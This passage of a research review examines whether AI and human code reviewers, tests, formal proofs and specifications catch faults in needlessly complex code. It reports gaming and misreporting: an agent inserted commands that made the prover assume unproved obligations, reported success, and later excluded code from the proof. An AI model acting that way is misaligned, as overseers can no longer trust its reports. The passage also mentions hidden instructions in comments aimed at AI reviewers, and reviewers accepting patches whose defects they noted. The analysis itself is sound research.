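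Penalizing a complexity score doesn't reliably prevent needless complexity. When Zhu and colleagues included a penalty for cognitive complexity in their reward, the repairs added more complexity than when they rewarded correctness alone (0.77 points against 0.68). They suspect the score is too coarse for small repairs.

Penalizing edits is safer than penalizing length when there is existing code to preserve, because compressing working code or deleting an old check counts as an edit. In an example from Ke and colleagues, a function should have rounded halves away from zero, so that 14.5 becomes 15 and −14.5 becomes −15, but it rounded them the wrong way. The model trained with the edit penalty fixed two lines. The model trained only for correctness replaced the whole function with one about half as long, which turned −14.5 into −14. If the tests had missed that case, a reward for short programs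 would have favored the shorter, incorrect function. An edit penalty can't offer this protection for new code, because there is no original to preserve.

### Whether reviewers catch more errors

None of the five code repair studies in this section measured whether people caught more errors in the smaller outputs. Ke, Luo, Goel and their colleagues used only automatic measures, and the annotators in Zhu and colleagues' study judged only which repair was easier to review and more faithful to the original.

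Yang and colleagues had three people with doctorates in computer science choose the more reasonable of two passing patches for each of 50 bugs. Their choices mostly agreed with edit distance. But Yang and colleagues had instructed them to prefer patches that avoided unnecessary changes, which explains some of that agreement.

The case for better oversight therefore depends on studies of human-written code. In one experiment, Baum and colleagues found that reviewers caught swapped values about twice as often in a small change as in a large one. Reducing a 60-line repair to one line could plausibly produce a gain of that kind. The preservation instruction has a much smaller average effect, roughly the difference between adding 25 tokens to a 100-token function and adding 15, and most reviewers would read the whole function either way.

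Any gain also has to outweigh the faults that shortening introduces. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 patches are faulty and reviewers catch half of those, so 50 get through. Pruning then deletes a needed check from 45 of the 900 sound patches, which brings the number of faulty patches to 145. If shorter patches help reviewers catch 60% of these, 58 get through, more than before. Reviewers would have to catch about 66% to keep the number at 50. That may be difficult, because the missing checks don't appear in the code they read, and the tests that passed without them won't reveal the faults either.

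## When tests and AI reviewers replace human reading

If people stopped reading code, needless complexity could no longer hide errors from them. Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that people should stop reading most code changes. AI agents would review AI-written code, and people would step in only when an agent is unsure or a change is risky.

Monperrus bases the case on earlier work and presents no new experiment. One study of Microsoft's practice concluded that code reviews "do not find bugs", meaning deep faults in logic, and are valuable for other reasons. Developers at large organizations still spend 10% to 15% of their working time on reviews. The share of SWE-bench issues that AI systems could fix rose from under 2% to over 70% in about two years. An agent can also read the whole project, run its tests and work at any hour.

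Monperrus calls human review of AI-written code a dead end. An agent can write hundreds of plausible lines faster than anyone can check them, so reviewers approve code because it looks right and the tests pass. Monperrus accepts that errors in AI-written code get past human readers, but concludes that people should stop reading it, not that developers should make it easier to read.

There is fairly strong evidence that human review is weak. Reviewers in the experiment by Baum and colleagues missed most of the faults in large changes, and *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a study of Mozilla in which 54% of reviews missed bugs in approved commits. But this doesn't make machine review adequate. SWE-bench measures how well agents write fixes, which is a different skill from finding faults in someone else's fixes.

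### Tests that check too little

A test covers only the inputs that its author chose, and sometimes it doesn't cover even those. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, examined a published set of 533 pairs of correct and faulty Python programs whose tests never ran. The tests had this form (the function here is invented):

```python
def check(candidate):
    assert candidate([4, 9, 2]) == 9
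    assert candidate([-5, -3]) == -3
```

Python reads this definition without running the assertions. To run them, the file also needs a line such as `check(largest)`, which the published tests lacked. As a result, all 533 supposedly correct programs passed, and so did the 252 faulty ones that loaded. When Farrag called the checks, every faulty program failed, along with 26 of the supposedly correct ones.

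Even when tests run, they can miss a lot. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) calculated that a stricter set of tests rejects 18.6% of the patches that had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests, across 39 agents. Some of the rejected patches may be fine, because the stricter tests come from the developers' fix and can require details that aren't in the issue. Someone has to decide which behavior the task requires before the test results are much use.

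### How many known bugs AI reviewers catch

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 pull requests from 98 open-source projects for *CRBugBench*, a benchmark of AI reviewers. Each pull request contained a bug that people later confirmed and fixed. Reviewers had caught half of these bugs before merging, and the other half were found afterwards.

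The best agent, running Claude Opus 5, named 71.9% of the bugs in its top five comments. Its predecessor from five months earlier, Opus 4.6, named 47.7%, so the best current figure is probably higher than 71.9%. Together, the agent and the original reviewers would have caught 82.1%. A good AI reviewer already finds more of these bugs in open-source code than the original reviewers did, which supports Monperrus. However, the benchmark leaves out bugs that nobody has found and doesn't count false alarms.

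Performance fell by up to 25.5% in two large private repositories. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects. Finding the rest required knowledge of the project, other files or a running program. Agents spent only about 8% of their steps running the code they were reviewing.

Human reviewers were better than agents at catching maintainability problems, though worse at catching severe bugs. If people stop reviewing, needlessly complex code may therefore be caught less often.

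### Reviewers that don't know the intent

Zietsman (2026) planted bugs in small functions to test what AI reviewers miss when nobody tells them what the code is for. Claude reviewed five functions with textbook bugs, such as a wrong leap-year rule, five times each, and found the bug every time.

The next five functions broke conventions of a particular trade. Claude still caught three of the bugs every time and a fourth in four reviews out of five. It never caught the fifth, in a function that estimated interest rates linearly when the bond market's convention is log-linear. The code was tidy and the calculation was sensible, so nothing in it indicated a mistake.

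A third experiment used four AI reviewers. In 20 reviews, none of them noticed that a function broke a medical coding rule about which diagnoses may come first. Another function swapped the reserve fuel times for jet and piston aircraft. Claude stated in all five of its reviews that the swapped values were the official rule.

Zietsman also wrote executable scenarios, which are examples of required behavior that a program can run against the code. They caught every bug, but Zietsman wrote them knowing where the bugs were, so the comparison doesn't show how many bugs ordinary scenarios would catch. It also doesn't show how well an AI reviewer would do with a specification, though the first run of the second experiment provides a hint. In that run, the code accidentally included comments stating the conventions, so the reviewer could compare the code with a written rule. Zietsman had to remove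 those comments to test review without a specification.

Such comments help only if they describe the code accurately. In one *CRBugBench* task, the code failed to implement a behavior stated in both a comment and the pull request's description, and every model endorsed the faulty condition. Monperrus also concedes that an attacker could hide instructions to an AI reviewer in a comment and that no complete defense exists.

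### Wrong patches that pass the tests

Shen and colleagues tested AI reviewers on 90 agent-written patches for Django, a Python web framework. All 90 had passed the benchmark's tests, so those tests couldn't identify the wrong ones. There were 55 wrong patches, according to stricter tests and some corrections to them. Three Claude models reviewed each patch alongside the original issue, and they could run code.

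| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted, low effort | Wrong patches accepted, high effort | Correct patches rejected, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 45% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 49% | 9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 51% | 11% |

The stricter tests reject about a sixth of the patches for Django. If a sixth of incoming patches are wrong, review by Opus at high effort raises the share of correct patches among those accepted from 83.3% to 91.2%. That is a useful improvement for about 12 cents a review, but 8.8% of the accepted patches would still be wrong.

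The acceptance rates may overstate the problem. An AI model compared the failing tests with the issues and judged that 32 of the 55 wrong patches failed tests of behavior the issue didn't require. It judged the behavior clearly required for only six, and Opus at high effort accepted one of those. Six patches are too few to give a reliable rate, and no person checked the model's judgments.

The reviewers also often noticed a defect and accepted the patch anyway. Across all the settings, 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong patch described the defect in their comments, where someone who looked only at the verdict would have missed it.

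### Reviewers that reject correct code

AI reviewers can also report faults that don't exist. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models short programs and asked whether each program met a written requirement. By Farrag's calculation, the models rejected an average of 41.9% of the correct programs when asked only for a verdict, and 60.7% when they also had to explain and fix any fault. The most common reason was a vague claim that the logic was wrong. In 14% of the rejections, the model invented a requirement.

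Farrag repeated the experiment with six newer models. Scored the same way, they rejected 14.9% and 20.3% of the programs labeled correct. Many of those rejections were right, because the programs had real defects and the benchmark had mislabeled them. After Farrag corrected the labels, the rates fell to 3.7% and 5.9%. False rejection therefore seems to be a much smaller problem than the original study suggested, at least for short programs.

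The newer models accepted only about 1% of the faulty programs, compared with 45% or more in the Django study. Farrag's programs were short and came with a written requirement. Their bugs made them fail available tests, whereas Shen and colleagues had chosen patches that passed such tests. The reviewers' accuracy therefore depends heavily on how clearly a fault contradicts the information they are given.

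### Whether length makes AI reviewers miss more

Ending human review wouldn't make needless complexity harmless if it also misleads machines. Yang and colleagues found that agents were less likely to catch a change's known bug when the change was larger. An increase of one standard deviation in size, measured on a logarithmic scale, lowered the odds of detection by 41%, which would reduce a 70% chance to 58%. Changes that mixed several kinds of files, such as source code, tests and settings, also had lower detection rates.

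This resembles the pattern in human reviewers, but it isn't direct evidence about padding. The extra lines in these changes may all have been necessary, and larger changes may contain harder bugs. A large change can also have several faults, so an agent might fill its top five comments with real problems other than the one the benchmark counts.

Other results support the same conclusion, with similar weaknesses. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), AI reviewers' F1 scores fell from at least 0.66 on small changes to 0.07 or less on changes of over 50 lines. But the short samples were mostly artificial and the long ones came from real projects, so length may not be the cause. *SWE-PRBench* (2026) found that every tested model detected fewer problems when given more surrounding context. In a study at the technology company Tencent, *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*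 (2026), models were worse at dismissing false bug alarms when the surrounding code was long.

Less is known about intricacy. *Does Confusing Code Confuse LLMs?* (2026), a pilot study in C++, notes that nobody had systematically tested whether the small code patterns that confuse people also confuse models.

Researchers have not tested human reviewers by adding padding around a fault while keeping the fault the same, and they appear not to have tested AI reviewers this way either. The experiment would be much easier to run with AI reviewers. At 12 cents a review, a thousand reviews would cost about $120.

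### Writers and reviewers from the same family

Monperrus's main answer to missed faults is to have several agents review each change, possibly using different models. That helps only if the agents miss different faults. If the models that write and review the code were trained on similar data, both may make the same mistake about what the code should do.

In practice, AI products often review their own work. Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, identified 248,641 pull requests that AI products both wrote and reviewed. In 84% of them, the same product did both. A product can use several models, though, so this isn't exactly the share in which a model family reviewed its own work.

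Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh sessions of Opus 4.6 together found 42.7% of the errors, while one session of Opus 4.6 and one of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Reviews by the same model also overlapped more. Of the errors that at least one of two reviews found, both found 52.2% when the same model did both reviews, and 37% to 46% when the models differed.

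This suggests that some blind spots are specific to one model. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so GPT-5.4 may have been the better reviewer. The same-model results also come from transcribed records without the original outputs, and Song excluded one run whose source was doubtful.

A reviewer from a different model family can still miss the same errors. In Zietsman's experiments, Gemini caught the swapped fuel times in every review but, like the other models, missed the medical coding rule. Yang and colleagues found that three pooled reviews from different models caught about as many bugs as three from GPT-5.6 Sol. However, people probably wrote most of that code, so the result is weak evidence about models that check their own family's work.

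Models may also favor their own code for its appearance. *Style, Not Self* (2026) had models choose between two solutions without knowing who wrote them. Claude Haiku chose its own over DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time, while Gemini and DeepSeek chose Claude's about 64% of the time. After the researchers standardized surface features such as documentation, Claude no longer showed a significant preference for its own work. A reviewer swayed by documentation could give padded code too much credit, although choosing between solutions is a different task from finding bugs.

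### Proofs about software

Formal verification replaces the reviewer's judgment with a program that proves code meets a written specification for every possible input. Lean plays the same role in mathematics. *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes AI agents that wrote about 76,000 lines of security software this way in SPARK, a form of Ada designed for such proofs. A tool called GNATprove proved all 49,280 proof obligations, which are statements that must hold for the code to be safe or correct. The total includes the obligations for a hash map that a person had written.

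One encryption module, FrodoKEM, took about six hours of human supervision, while a junior developer took six weeks to write and prove a similar one by hand. The proofs succeeded despite needless complexity in the code. The agent copied FrodoKEM's logic for each key size instead of writing it once, and some comments didn't match the code.

For most modules, though, the proofs established only that the program wouldn't fail while running, for example by reading past the end of a list. They didn't establish that it computed the right thing. In the software for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, the agent combined the ingredients of each encryption key in the wrong order:

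- Standard: HASH(K ‖ H ‖ X ‖ session_id)
- Agent's code: HASH(K ‖ X ‖ H ‖ session_id)

The ‖ sign joins values end to end. GNATprove proved every obligation, because none of them covered the order of the values. The agent's program could begin a connection with OpenSSH, an independent implementation, and the fault appeared only when the two exchanged their first encrypted message.

FrodoKEM had a similar fault. Its encoder always packed two bits into each number, which is right only for the smallest version of the scheme. The proofs passed despite this mistake, and the official test values for the larger versions later exposed it.

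The agent also cheated by inserting commands that made GNATprove assume some obligations it couldn't prove, then reporting success. A person noticed, and Philipp forbade this. The agent then began to exclude pieces of code from the proof, which is sometimes legitimate, so a simple ban wouldn't work. People still had to check which parts the proof covered and whether the specification matched the published standard.

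### What people read instead

Suppose an agent writes a function that splits a list into pages, a task adapted from an example of Zietsman's. The function might have five lines or 60. Someone who doesn't want to read it could read this specification, which a program can check:

```text
Given 12 items and a page size of 4:
  page 0 holds items 1 to 4
  page 2 holds items 9 to 12
  page 3 is empty
```

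Someone reading the specification no longer has to trace loops, but does have to decide whether the first page should be page 0 and whether a request past the end should return nothing or an error. If the website numbers its pages from 1, a specification that starts at page 0 is wrong, and code that meets it will show the second page to anyone who asks for page 1.

An agent asked to be thorough could easily write 40 such lines, most repeating the same cases for other list lengths. If one line wrongly requires page 3 to repeat items 9 to 12, the reader has to find it among the other 39. One rule could replace most of them: page n holds items n × size + 1 to (n + 1) × size, stopping at the end of the list. The rule covers every length, but examples are easier to compare with what users expect. A minimal sufficient specification would probably contain the rule and two or three examples.

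Review summaries can be padded too. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) reports that existing AI reviewers comment too much on style and too little on correctness. In *CRBugBench*, Claude Opus 5 wrote an average of about 1,200 words per review. When Yang and colleagues asked for more comprehensive findings, the average rose to about 1,800 words, but the top five comments caught no more of the known bugs, so the extra words were mostly needless for someone who reads only those five. The same request lengthened GPT-5.6 Sol's reviews from about 390 words to 620, and the share of bugs caught rose from 57% to 63%.

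Yang and colleagues also cite a controlled study in which expert developers received AI-written reviews. The reviews helped them find more minor problems, but did not help them find additional serious ones or save time. Anyone who doubts a comment has to check it against the code, and needless complexity makes that harder.
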